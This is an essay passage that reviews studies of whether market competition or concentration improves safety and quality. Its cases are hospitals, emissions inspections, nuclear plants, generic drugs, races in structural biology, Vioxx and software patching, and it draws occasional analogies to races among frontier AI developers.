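Hospital deaths are common enough to count. In the mid-2000s an average English hospital admitted about 360 emergency heart attack patients a year, and more than 40 of them died there within four weeks. One year's records from 120 hospitals contain roughly 5,000 such deaths. Governments have also changed how hospitals compete, for national reasons that had little to do with the death rate at any one hospital. Economists call such outside changes natural experiments, and they make it much less likely that safety is driving concentration rather than the reverse.

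### England's reform of 2006

The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge. Until 2006, local health agencies chose which hospitals would treat local patients and bargained with those hospitals every year over price, waiting times and volume. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. The government also fixed the price of almost every procedure. A hospital could now raise its income only by attracting more patients, and it couldn't attract them by charging less.

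Suppose the fixed price of an operation is £5,000 and treating one more patient costs £4,000. A £50,000 improvement in nursing pays for itself if it attracts more than 50 extra patients. A hospital with three rivals nearby might well gain that many, but a hospital that is alone in its county has no rivals to draw them from. The incentive depends on the price exceeding the cost of treating another patient. At a price of £3,500, the hospital would lose £500 on each extra patient and would be better off financially if it deterred them.

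Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform covered all of England at once, so there was no control group. But it exposed some hospitals to much more competition than others, because patients in Manchester had several hospitals within reach and patients in remote areas had few. The researchers tested whether death rates had fallen more where concentration was lower. Because good hospitals tend to gain market share, the researchers calculated the HHI from patients' predicted choices, based on distance, illness and type of hospital.

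After the reform, a 10 percent lower HHI was associated with 2.46 percent fewer heart attack deaths. At the average death rate of 13.2 percent, that is about 129 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 132. Deaths from all causes were about 0.7 percent lower for the same difference in HHI. Hospitals in less concentrated markets did not spend more, and their patients went home slightly sooner. The average HHI was about 4,350, which is between the values for markets with two and three equal-sized hospitals, so these markets were much closer to monopoly than those in the airline studies.

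The reform hardly changed market structure. The average HHI fell by only 118 points between 2003 and 2007, and the researchers got almost the same estimate when they used only each hospital's concentration before the reform. In 2003, under the old rules, heart attack patients were more likely to die in less concentrated markets, but by 2007, under the new rules, they were less likely to.

Gaynor and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. This is reassuring, because a lasting trend in favor of city hospitals should have shown up then too. But without controls for the patients and staff at each hospital, the estimated effect on in-hospital heart attack deaths was less than half as large and could be due to chance. The effect also fell by about 45 percent when the researchers restored hospitals with few heart attack patients to the sample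 and gave more weight to those with many. The study has only one year of data from after the reform.

In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) used a different method to study the same reform. They tracked heart attack deaths quarter by quarter from 2002 to 2008. Before mid-2006, death rates moved in parallel in more and less competitive areas. Afterwards, they fell faster in the more competitive areas, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of competition. The two studies cover many of the same deaths, so this one is better evidence that the result holds under a different method than that it would hold in another country.

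### When hospitals also competed on price

England had tried hospital competition before. From 1991, local agencies bought care in bulk from hospitals that could bid on price as well as quality. The government promoted this competition until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997, so researchers could study both its introduction and its removal.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and quality* (2008) that heart attack patients were more likely to die where hospitals faced more competition, but waiting times were shorter. Cooper and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have moved resources toward reducing waiting times and improving other things that were easy to observe. In 1995, a local agency could check prices and waiting lists but had very little information about how many patients died.

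The price rule may not explain the whole difference between the two reforms, because the later one also introduced public information on quality and let individual patients choose their hospital. Many observers also think the earlier market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. The contrast still fits the theory well, since a hospital that can win contracts by being cheaper has a reason to save money on care that the buyer can't judge.

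### The dispute over heart attacks

Critics doubted that the 2006 results were strong evidence. Bevan and Skellern, who reviewed both periods for the *British Medical Journal* in 2011, questioned whether the evidence supported the government's plans to extend competition.

If competition worked by attracting patients, it would be surprising to find its effects in heart attack care, because people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital. An ambulance takes them to the nearest one, and the reform gave patients a choice only for planned treatment. Even for planned treatment, only 45 percent of patients in a government survey remembered being offered a choice.

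The researchers argue that competition for planned operations improved the management of the whole hospital. Cooper and colleagues cite work by Bloom and others, who found better management at English hospitals facing more competition, and lower heart attack mortality at better-managed hospitals. Gaynor and colleagues add that deaths from causes other than heart attacks fell too, and that hospitals with low death rates gained more patients after the reform than hospitals with high ones. Few patients can judge a hospital themselves, but family doctors can see how the hundreds of patients they refer fare.

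It is less certain that heart attack deaths reflect the quality of the rest of a hospital. In the American data described below, hospitals that did well with heart attacks were no better than others at replacing hips and knees. The effect on all deaths is therefore the better guide to what the English reform achieved, and it is small. Gaynor and colleagues calculated that the change in concentration up to 2007 reduced hospital deaths by 0.2 percent.

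Later European research also tends to link competition with better care, but the evidence is not conclusive. A review of 14 studies, *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (2024), found that competition was associated with better care in eight and worse care in one. The other five had mixed results or found no link.

### American patients with fixed prices

Medicare pays American hospitals a largely fixed amount for each kind of admission, which allows a similar test. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied older patients from cities and suburbs who had heart attacks in 1985, 1988, 1991 and 1994. They used travel distances to predict which hospitals would compete for a patient, a method the English researchers later borrowed.

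In the 1980s competition between hospitals raised costs and may have saved some lives, so its overall value was unclear. From 1991, heart attack patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter, and their treatment cost about 8 percent more. About a third of heart attack patients died within a year at that time, so the difference is a little over 4 percent of those deaths. The spread of managed care, in which insurers bargain with hospitals on their members' behalf, explains part of the change between the decades.

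Other researchers used similar methods in California and found more deaths where competition was stronger. They argued that Medicare paid hospitals there less than it cost to treat a heart attack. If so, hospitals lost money on each extra patient, and competition would have given them no reason to improve.

*Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* (Colla, Bynum and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with records from 1,376 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. It compared patients who were profitable to treat with patients who probably were not. The second group was people dying with advanced dementia, who stay a long time and need a lot of nursing. The researchers counted feeding tubes as a sign of poor care because geriatricians regard them as a burden on such patients.

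Feeding tubes were more common where hospitals faced more competition. An increase of two standard deviations in competition went with a 1.4 percentage point increase in the share of these patients who had tubes, which averaged 6.2 percent. When the researchers used predicted instead of actual patient numbers and included all their controls, the estimate was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level. The direction fits the theory, but this is the weakest of the hospital designs because it compares places at one time instead of following them through a reform.

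In the same study, Colla and colleagues found almost no link between competition and complications after hip and knee replacements. In theory, competition should matter more for these operations than for any emergency, because they are profitable and patients plan them weeks ahead. One likely reason for the result is that there were no public figures on complications, so even patients with time to choose had little information for comparing hospitals.

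### Hospital mergers

A merger removes a competitor directly, so it is closer than a change in payment rules to what people propose for frontier AI. Hayford (2012) examined 40 hospital mergers in California between 1990 and 2006 and tested whether patients' outcomes varied with their neighborhood's exposure to a merger. Mergers were associated with 1.7 percent more deaths in hospital and 3.7 percent more bypass surgery and angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries. The increase in deaths is relative, so a death rate of 10 percent would become about 10.2 percent.

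*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020), a larger and more recent study, found no such harm. It compared 246 American hospitals that were acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that were not. Mortality and readmissions did not change significantly, though patients' ratings of their experience became slightly worse. Many acquisitions join hospitals in different cities and so remove little local competition, which makes an average over all acquisitions weaker evidence about monopoly than Hayford's local measure.

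*The Anatomy of a Hospital System Merger*, by Gaynor, Sacarny and colleagues, examined whether a merger of two for-profit hospital chains spread good practice, as supporters of mergers expect. The buyer sent in managers and aligned the acquired hospitals' electronic records with its own, but the researchers detected no improvement in performance.

Rural hospitals may be an exception. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (2021) reports that the share of heart attack patients who died in merged hospitals varied between 7.8 and 10.9 percent before the mergers and fell to 4.3 percent five years after them. A merger does little to reduce competition when a small hospital has no close rival, and the hospital may benefit greatly from a partner with specialists. However, the five-year figure doesn't cover exactly the same hospitals as the earlier figures,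 so the fall may partly reflect which hospitals had five years of records after merging.

### Inspectors whose customers want leniency

In all these cases the patient was the person at risk, but in vehicle inspection the customer can want the dangerous product. Many American states leave emissions tests to private garages. A driver whose car pollutes too much still wants it to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust. The garage earns little from the test but may earn thousands of dollars from a loyal customer's future repairs.

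Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The effect was stronger for cars whose tests were easier to rig, which suggests that lenient testing, and not just cleaner cars in busy areas, explains at least part of it. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could cheat by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a different one, while newer cars had a computer check that is harder to fool. New stations, which had few customers and could not compete by charging less, were more lenient than established ones.

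Studies in California, Mexico and New York estimate that between 20 and 50 percent of cars that should fail emissions tests pass through fraud. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when regulators tightened the emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Competition had a tiny effect in New York, though. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, estimated that each extra station within a fifth of a mile changed the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, when 93 percent of cars already passed. They suspected that New York had too much competition for one more rival to matter, so they studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. About half of the roughly 50 markets they studied had a single firm. In 13 markets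 the government brought in new firms, mainly because the number of cars had grown.

When a rival entered, older cars became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the full inspection at the existing station. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations failed about half as many cars on emissions. Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. Pass rates began to rise two quarters before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing firm was already building a reputation for easy tests. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect.

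Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in the markets with a new competitor. That seems high, since cars are only one source of the fine particles measured, and an earlier Californian study found that repairing cars that failed their tests had no measurable effect on the air. The change in pass rates is much firmer evidence. The researchers found no effect on road accidents, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to fix bad brakes.

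Chile's tests are better evidence about monopoly than New York's because they include the step from one firm to two. A researcher who had studied only New York or Santiago, where many firms already competed, might have wrongly concluded that competition among inspectors was harmless.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Price-regulated utilities sold roughly half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States to independent power producers after states began to open their electricity markets in the 1990s. Several of these producers built up large fleets. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to increase profits.

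Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares reactors before and after these sales with reactors that stayed with their utilities. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious rule violations and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

This is better explained by how reactor owners earn money than by pressure from customers, since a household can't choose its electricity by how safely a particular reactor operates. An independent producer earns money only while its reactor is running, whereas a regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the rates it charged. A fault that shuts the plant down is therefore expensive for the independent producer, and many of the precautions that prevent shutdowns also prevent accidents.

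The sales simultaneously changed who owned the plants, how the plants earned money and how large the operating company was, so Hausman's study can't isolate the effect of consolidation. It also couldn't measure the chance of a meltdown, which would harm neighbors far more than the owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept inspectors at every plant throughout, and the sales may have been harmless partly because of those inspectors.

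### Prices, visible quality and who is harmed

| Setting | Prices | What buyers could judge | Who bore the harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Negotiated | Price and waiting times | Patients | More heart attack deaths with more competition |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Some quality, often through family doctors | Patients | Fewer deaths with more competition |
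| Medicare heart attack patients from 1991 | Largely fixed | Some quality | Patients | Fewer deaths with more competition |
| Medicare dementia patients | Largely fixed, perhaps below cost | Very little | Patients | Probably more feeding tubes with more competition |
| Vehicle inspection | Fixed by the state or by tender | How easily a car would pass | Mainly bystanders | More lenient tests with more competition |
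| Nuclear plants | From regulated to market prices | Nothing about safety | Workers and neighbors | No loss of safety after the sales |

Fixed prices aren't enough to make competition safe, since the inspection stations had them too. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want. Patients wanted survival, or at least some signs of good care, while drivers wanted a certificate. Letting firms set their own prices doesn't always lower quality, either. In India, local pharmacies sold better medicines at lower prices after a chain store opened nearby.

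Chile's honest monopolies were also unusual because the government set their prices by auction, inspected them often and could take away their licenses. A station with no rivals gained nothing by passing a dirty car and could lose its business if officials caught it. Barahona and colleagues propose keeping the auction and giving each area to one firm. Where that is politically impossible, they would assign each driver to a station and charge them a tax for switching. This would leave several firms in the market, but none could easily win customers by being lenient.

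## Medicines: price competition, quality failures and research races

American hospitals that buy generic drugs, the copies that other companies may sell once a patent expires, can compare almost nothing except price, and the makers are free to cut their prices. This is nearly the opposite of the position English patients were in after 2006.

### Cheap injectables and unseen factories

In 2011, 251 drugs went into shortage in the United States. Woodcock and Wosinska of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that 73 percent of them were sterile injectables, including cancer drugs, anesthetics and epinephrine for emergencies. In *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), they traced the shortages to a market in which buyers cannot observe quality and therefore do not reward it.

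Every drug maker has to meet the FDA's minimum manufacturing standards, but inspectors don't measure how far a factory exceeds them. Companies also treat their supply chains as trade secrets, so hospitals rarely know which factory made a drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), a federal task force report, hospitals pool their orders through purchasing organizations, and by 2018 the four largest had about 90 percent of the market for medical supplies. Some contracts let these organizations drop a maker as soon as a rival offers a lower price.

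Suppose two companies sell a drug for $3 a vial, and each spends 40 cents per vial maintaining its factory. If one stops maintenance and offers the drug for $2.70, the other has to match the price or lose the contract. Maintenance is the easiest thing to cut because the buyer won't notice, so the second company stops it too. Nothing may go wrong for years. Then a machine breaks down or a batch is found to be contaminated, and the company has to halt production.

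The task force examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that manufacturing or quality problems caused 62 percent of the shortages. Modernizing a factory to fix such problems can cost more than $100 million, while the median generic product brought in about $300,000 in a quarter. The cost is usually spread over many products, but a company may still decide that an old drug isn't worth the investment.

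Drug makers face only a small penalty for failing to supply a drug. Contracts may require the maker to cover the extra cost of buying from someone else, but this helps little if nobody else has the drug. The purchasing organization bears little of the cost of a shortage, most of which falls on hospitals, insurers and patients. The FDA sometimes relaxes its enforcement to keep an essential drug available, and Woodcock and Wosinska warn that this may encourage makers to take more risks with quality.

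These markets are also highly concentrated. The task force cites Conti and Berndt's finding that 40 percent of generic drug markets had a single maker and that the median market had two. With two makers, the HHI is at least 5,000. Yet the makers often had little power over prices, because their customers bought through a few large organizations and other companies could enter the market. For the average drug in shortage, three companies had permission to sell it but chose not to.

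Having few makers did make the shortages worse. If one of two equal makers shuts down, the other has to double its output to fill the gap, but drug factories typically run at more than 80 percent of capacity, so they can increase output by less than a quarter. New or existing makers replaced at least half of the missing supply in only 42 percent of the shortages. A market can therefore have the price pressure of fierce competition and still be as fragile as a monopoly.

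### How strong is the evidence on profits?

The task force compared the drugs in shortage with similar drugs that stayed available. Prices of 86 shortage drugs had been falling by 2.5 percent a year, while prices of the comparison drugs rose by 2.9 percent. But the task force seems to have picked those 86 because their prices and revenues were declining, which would weaken the comparison as evidence that low prices lead to shortages. The other 77 shortage drugs showed no such decline, so low prices can't be the whole explanation.

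The Medicare Modernization Act, which reduced what Medicare paid for many injectable drugs, provides a better test. The economist Ali Yurukoglu found that shortages were less likely when manufacturers' margins were higher. In related work that the task force describes, Yurukoglu and colleagues found that shortages rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients. Because the cut affected some drugs much more than others, a hidden industry-wide trend is less likely to explain the result.

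Higher margins may have helped by paying for maintenance or spare capacity, but they may also have attracted more manufacturers. As with the airlines, a benefit from higher profits is not evidence that having fewer firms helps.

Woodcock and Wosinska proposed giving buyers a measure of manufacturing quality. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* compares this measure with restaurant grades. The task force recommended a rating system in 2019, but Duke-Margolis (2023) found that buyers still chose manufacturers largely on the lowest price.

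### Where a factory is and what happens to patients

Shortages show that production stopped, but not whether poor-quality drugs had already harmed patients. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, looked for such harm by comparing drugs made in different countries. They identified the factories' locations from drug-labeling data that earlier researchers had not used, then matched 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 percent of them from India, with 1,159 from advanced economies. The matched drugs had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration (The Medical Republic, *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*).

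Drugs from India had 54 percent more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability or death, than drugs from the United States, according to ScienceAlert. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business reports that older generics accounted for the difference. This is consistent with price competition reducing quality over time, since the makers of older drugs have usually competed on price for longer.

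But the study compares countries, not levels of competition, so it offers little evidence on how many makers a market should have. Inspections may explain part of the difference, because the FDA generally arranges overseas visits in advance, which gives factories time to hide problems. An adverse event report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. In Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region dependent*, an alliance of Indian drug companies replied that the same approval standards apply in both countries and that Indian factories face more scrutiny. The findings are still a reason to worry about quality that buyers can't see.

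### A pharmacy chain in Hyderabad

Price competition and better medicine went together in Hyderabad, India. Bennett and Yin (2014), in *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, studied what happened when MedPlus, a large pharmacy chain, opened stores among small independent shops. In 2010 the chain named 18 neighborhoods it wanted to enter, but it found suitable premises in only seven. The researchers compared these seven with the other 11 and two similar neighborhoods. This comes close to a natural experiment because the availability of premises largely determined where the chain opened.

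Trained shoppers visited 100 independent pharmacies before the openings and again a year after the first survey. They asked for two common antibiotics, ciprofloxacin and amoxicillin, and let the pharmacist choose the brand. A laboratory then tested the tablets against India's official standard, checking whether they contained between 90 and 110 percent of the stated dose, dissolved properly and had consistent weights.

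At first, about 97 percent of samples met the standard in both groups of neighborhoods. A year later, the share had fallen to about 93 percent where MedPlus had not opened, but had barely changed at independent pharmacies near a new MedPlus. The estimated benefit of a MedPlus opening is 4.3 percentage points. Weather may explain the decline elsewhere, because the second survey took place in hotter and more humid conditions, which damage antibiotics. MedPlus's arrival therefore seems to have led nearby shops to protect their medicines better, or to buy better ones, when quality would otherwise have fallen.

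Prices at the independent shops fell by about 2 percent relative to the other neighborhoods, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effects were much larger for brands from smaller manufacturers, where pharmacists had more choice over price and quality. For these brands, the share of samples that met the standard rose by 20 percentage points relative to the other neighborhoods, and prices fell by 12 percent.

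The large estimate for smaller brands depends on only about 19 failed samples, about 7 percent of the 276 samples of these brands that the shoppers bought. So the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size. Bennett and Yin (2019), the published version, again reports a 5 percent improvement in quality and a 2 percent fall in prices.

Most of the improvement in smaller brands came from better samples of the same manufacturers' drugs, not from switching manufacturers. UCLA Anderson Review explains that the independent shops had begun buying from fewer wholesalers, apparently because they were choosing more carefully. Customers noticed some of the change and rated local brands more highly after the chain arrived. They were poor judges of quality overall, but even a rough sense of quality can give a shop a reason to improve when its customers can go somewhere better.

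These neighborhoods already had many pharmacies, so the study doesn't compare a monopoly with competition. New independent shops also opened at the same rate in both groups. The difference came from a rival that bought directly from manufacturers and could sell good medicine cheaply. American hospitals had no comparable way to recognize a better factory, and the makers of injectables had no cheap way to improve their factories.

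### What racing does to scientific work

A race to be first can lower quality even without price competition. In science, whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this affects the quality of research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

This field is unusual in having objective measures of how well someone did the work. Scientists grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays and fit a model of its structure to the results. Hill and Stein combined three standard measures:

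- Resolution is the smallest distance that the X-ray data can distinguish.
- The R-free value shows how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside while fitting it.
- Ramachandran outliers are parts of the protein that the model bends at physically unlikely angles.

The researchers studied 20,434 newly solved structures. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Ordinary laboratories were more than 60 percent more likely to end up in a race over projects at the 90th percentile of potential than over projects at the 10th. They finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

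Important proteins might be harder to study. To account for this, Hill and Stein compared structural genomics groups with other scientists. These groups receive public money to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. They publish about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. If important proteins were merely harder to study, structural genomics groups and other scientists should do worse on them to a similar degree.

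The genomics groups' work was about 0.26 standard deviations lower in quality on high-potential projects, and other scientists' work was about 0.65 lower. Hill and Stein use the difference, about 0.4, as their estimate of the harm from racing. By the same method, they estimate that racing shortened a project by more than four months. The estimate of harm may be too low if the genomics groups also race a little, or too high if they choose their important proteins differently.

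Simply comparing projects that ended up in a race with those that did not gives a less clear result. The projects in a race finished about five months sooner, but their quality was no lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists work in secret and respond to the chance of having a rival, not to whether one exists. That is reasonable, but it means the finding about quality depends on their measure of each project's potential and on the comparison with the genomics groups.

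Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, asking each to imagine a project with promising early results. Participants expected to finish in 11 months if they read that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they read that one was unlikely. But those facing a likely rival planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on a combined measure. Surveys in other scientific fields gave broadly similar results.

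Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they often had to grow new crystals and repeat the whole experiment. The first improved version took 3.1 years to appear, on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

One remedy they suggest is to let the first team that successfully starts a project finish it without competition, which would give that team a small, temporary monopoly. The genomics groups' experience suggests another approach, which is to reduce the reward for being first. These groups did more careful work on important proteins because they had less to gain from being first, even though other teams could still study the same proteins.

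The results support the basic assumption of the AI race models that the threat of a rival can lead people to finish sooner and do worse work. They don't show that four rivals are worse than one, because Hill and Stein recorded whether a project was in a race, not how many teams took part.

### Races between drug companies

Drug companies also race, but a regulator decides how much testing they must do before they can sell a drug. A company that comes second also loses less than a scientist who does, because two similar drugs can both make a lot of money. Pressure can still cause mistakes within a trial. Hill and Stein describe how AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, probably because of extreme time pressure. To correct the error, the company would have had to enroll new volunteers and start again.

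Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a more serious case. In the 1990s, Merck and a rival, Searle, were developing arthritis drugs meant to damage the stomach less than older painkillers. The FDA approved Searle's Celebrex at the end of December 1998 and Vioxx less than five months later. By 2003, Vioxx was earning about $2.5 billion a year.

Merck then ran a large trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It was, but 20 of the roughly 4,000 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 of a similar number taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks to explain the whole difference.

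Merck kept selling Vioxx for more than four years after the VIGOR results, and the FDA did not add the heart findings to the drug's label until 2002. In 2004 another trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in people at risk of bowel tumors. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. The total of 72 events was just above the 68 that a study needs for a good chance of detecting a doubled risk. Doctors treating individual patients could hardly have noticed the danger, because heart attacks are common in older people.

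The evidence for blaming the harm from Vioxx on the race with Celebrex is weak. The trials before approval involved about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks. A company without a rival could have submitted the same results and received the same approval. Rivalry may even have helped to reveal the danger. Proof that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach would have given Merck an advantage over Celebrex, and the trial meant to provide that proof exposed the heart risk.

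The rivalry probably mattered more after VIGOR. A prominent warning about heart attacks could have led patients to switch to Celebrex, so Merck had a strong reason to prefer the harmless explanation. But a monopolist would also have had billions of dollars in sales to protect, and its patients would have had no similar drug to switch to. Researchers would also have lost a useful comparison. In 2005 David Graham of the FDA and colleagues reported that Californian patients taking Vioxx had about 60 percent higher odds of serious heart disease than those taking Celebrex.

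## Software: security flaws, patches and dependence on one supplier

Most software goes on sale with security flaws that attackers can use to break into computers. The vendor (the company that makes the software) later releases patches to repair them. Researchers can often find out when a vendor learned of a flaw and when it released the patch. The time between those dates reflects safety investment more directly than an airline's accident count does, because it depends partly on how many engineers the vendor assigns to the repair.

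Patching time doesn't show how many flaws a product had at release, because a vendor that patches quickly may have sold a buggier product. In *Sell First Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model two competing vendors and find that the one offering customers greater value releases its product sooner and with more bugs, then spends more on patching.

### When several vendors share a flaw

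Vendors often use the same code, so one flaw can affect several products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the number of vendors sharing a flaw affects how quickly each one patches it. Its data covered many kinds of software between 2000 and 2003, according to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017).

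Suppose a flaw in shared image-reading code affects two rival word processors and a medical scanner. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack the other two products. This threat of disclosure gives all three vendors a reason to hurry, even though the scanner maker doesn't compete with the others. The word processor vendors have a second reason, because customers may compare their response times and leave the slower one.

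The 2010 article found that both rivals and non-rivals affected patching time. An earlier workshop version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that the threat of disclosure brought a patch forward by about 24 days and competition for customers by 52. If the two effects can be added together, about a third of the improvement came from the threat of disclosure.

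This comparison is less open to reverse causation than a regression of accidents on market concentration, because a careful vendor has little control over how many others share a flaw. But flaws in widely used code may get more attention from researchers, which could speed up repairs even without competition.

In the workshop version, a vendor with 10 percent higher sales also released its patches about 2.5 days sooner. This fits the theory of up-front safety costs, since a patch costs about the same to write however many people use it. If the relationship held for larger changes, a merger that doubled a vendor's sales would bring patches forward by about 18 days, much less than the 52-day reduction from competition for customers.

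Vendors still leave each other's users exposed when they patch shared code at different times. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 flaws in code that two applications shared and found that the two patches came a median of 11 days apart, with a longest gap of 118 days.

### Web browsers

Jo studied a single market and found that vendors patched faster when they had fewer competitors. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money mainly from search advertising. In Jo's model, users divide themselves among browsers according to how secure each one is, except for a share B who never switch. With n equally placed firms, each firm's security is proportional to

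√((1 − B)(n − 1)) / n.

In a model where everyone needs a browser, a monopolist provides no security because a safer browser would attract no new users. Each firm provides the most security when there are two. With four firms, each provides 87 percent as much as in a duopoly, and with eight, 66 percent, because each has fewer users to gain. If half of all users never switch, security is 29 percent lower for any number of firms. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, by contrast, a monopolist makes the safest product because it can sell more of it.

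Jo tested this with 586 browser flaws that vendors learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. The average patch took 100 days. Vendors patched about five days faster with one fewer browser on the market, and about 9 to 11 days faster when the HHI was 1,000 points higher. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and finds an effect in the same direction.

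The evidence is weaker than a sample of 586 flaws might suggest, because Jo measured concentration once a quarter for the whole market, which gives only 40 separate readings. Anything else that changed between those quarters could explain some of the effect. In addition, about three-quarters of the flaws were in one browser, Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

Jo also concludes that very dominant browsers were slower to patch and did not patch faster when they had fewer rivals. This result is fragile. Only about 9 percent of the flaws were in a browser with at least half the market. For such browsers, one statistical method implies that losing a rival added about a day to patching time, while the other implies that it added 59 percent. The second method also implies that dominant browsers were slower than others only when the market had five or fewer browsers, and it had about seven on average.

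Both sets of findings can be right. A vendor may hurry to repair a flaw when a rival is repairing the same one, even if a seventh browser leaves every vendor with less to gain from security in general. Jo's market never had fewer than four browsers with more than 0.5 percent of users, so the data can't be used to test the model's prediction about monopoly.

Outside pressure may lead vendors to patch faster even if the number of firms stays the same. Groups that search for flaws usually give the vendor three to six months before publishing what they find. Jo found that vendors patched nearly 50 days sooner when publication came on time. But some of these groups publish as soon as a patch is ready, so a quick patch can also cause timely publication, and the estimate is probably too high. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010)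 also links disclosure with faster patches, and *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) finds that vendors act faster under pressure from legislation.

### The danger of a monoculture

Market concentration affects how much damage a failure does as well as how hard a vendor works to prevent it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts, argued that dependence on Microsoft had made any serious flaw in Windows a danger to society. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the operating software sold to American consumers in 2002. A worm, a program that copies itself between computers, was therefore very likely to reach another computer running Windows. Backup computers gave little protection because they had the same flaws.

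Suppose each operating system has a 10 percent chance a year of a flaw that disables every computer running it. If everyone uses the same system, there is a 10 percent chance of losing all the computers. If two independent systems each have half the market, there is an 18 percent chance of losing half the computers and a 1 percent chance of losing all of them. The average loss is the same, but the chance of at least one failure is nearly twice as high with two systems, as Bostrom's argument about AI developers would predict. Diversity is still worth having if losing every computer is more than twice as bad as losing half. This would be true for hospitals that could send patients to one another if only half of them lost their computers. Diversity is worth less if the two systems share code, because the same flaw can then disable both.

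Geer and colleagues also thought that monopoly made the flaws themselves more common. They argued that Microsoft had tied its programs closely together to make it hard for customers to leave, and that the resulting complexity created more mistakes. They expected Microsoft's operating systems to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, but they based this on the size of the programs and a rule of thumb about complexity, without counting flaws. A trade association that had long criticized Microsoft's market power published their report, although the association said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

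The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that separating Microsoft's operating system business from its applications business would have little value, since this would create two monopolies. It proposed that Microsoft publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible products. It also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

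One counterargument is that a large vendor can afford better security, and that one without close rivals can delay products to improve it. Geer and colleagues conceded that Microsoft had begun to delay products for security reasons, but took this as further evidence of its monopoly power. A dominant vendor can also introduce some diversity into its own software. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, so that an attack that worked on one computer would be less likely to work on the next. Geer had lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the 2003 report. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt vindicated but thought the risks of monoculture were unchanged.

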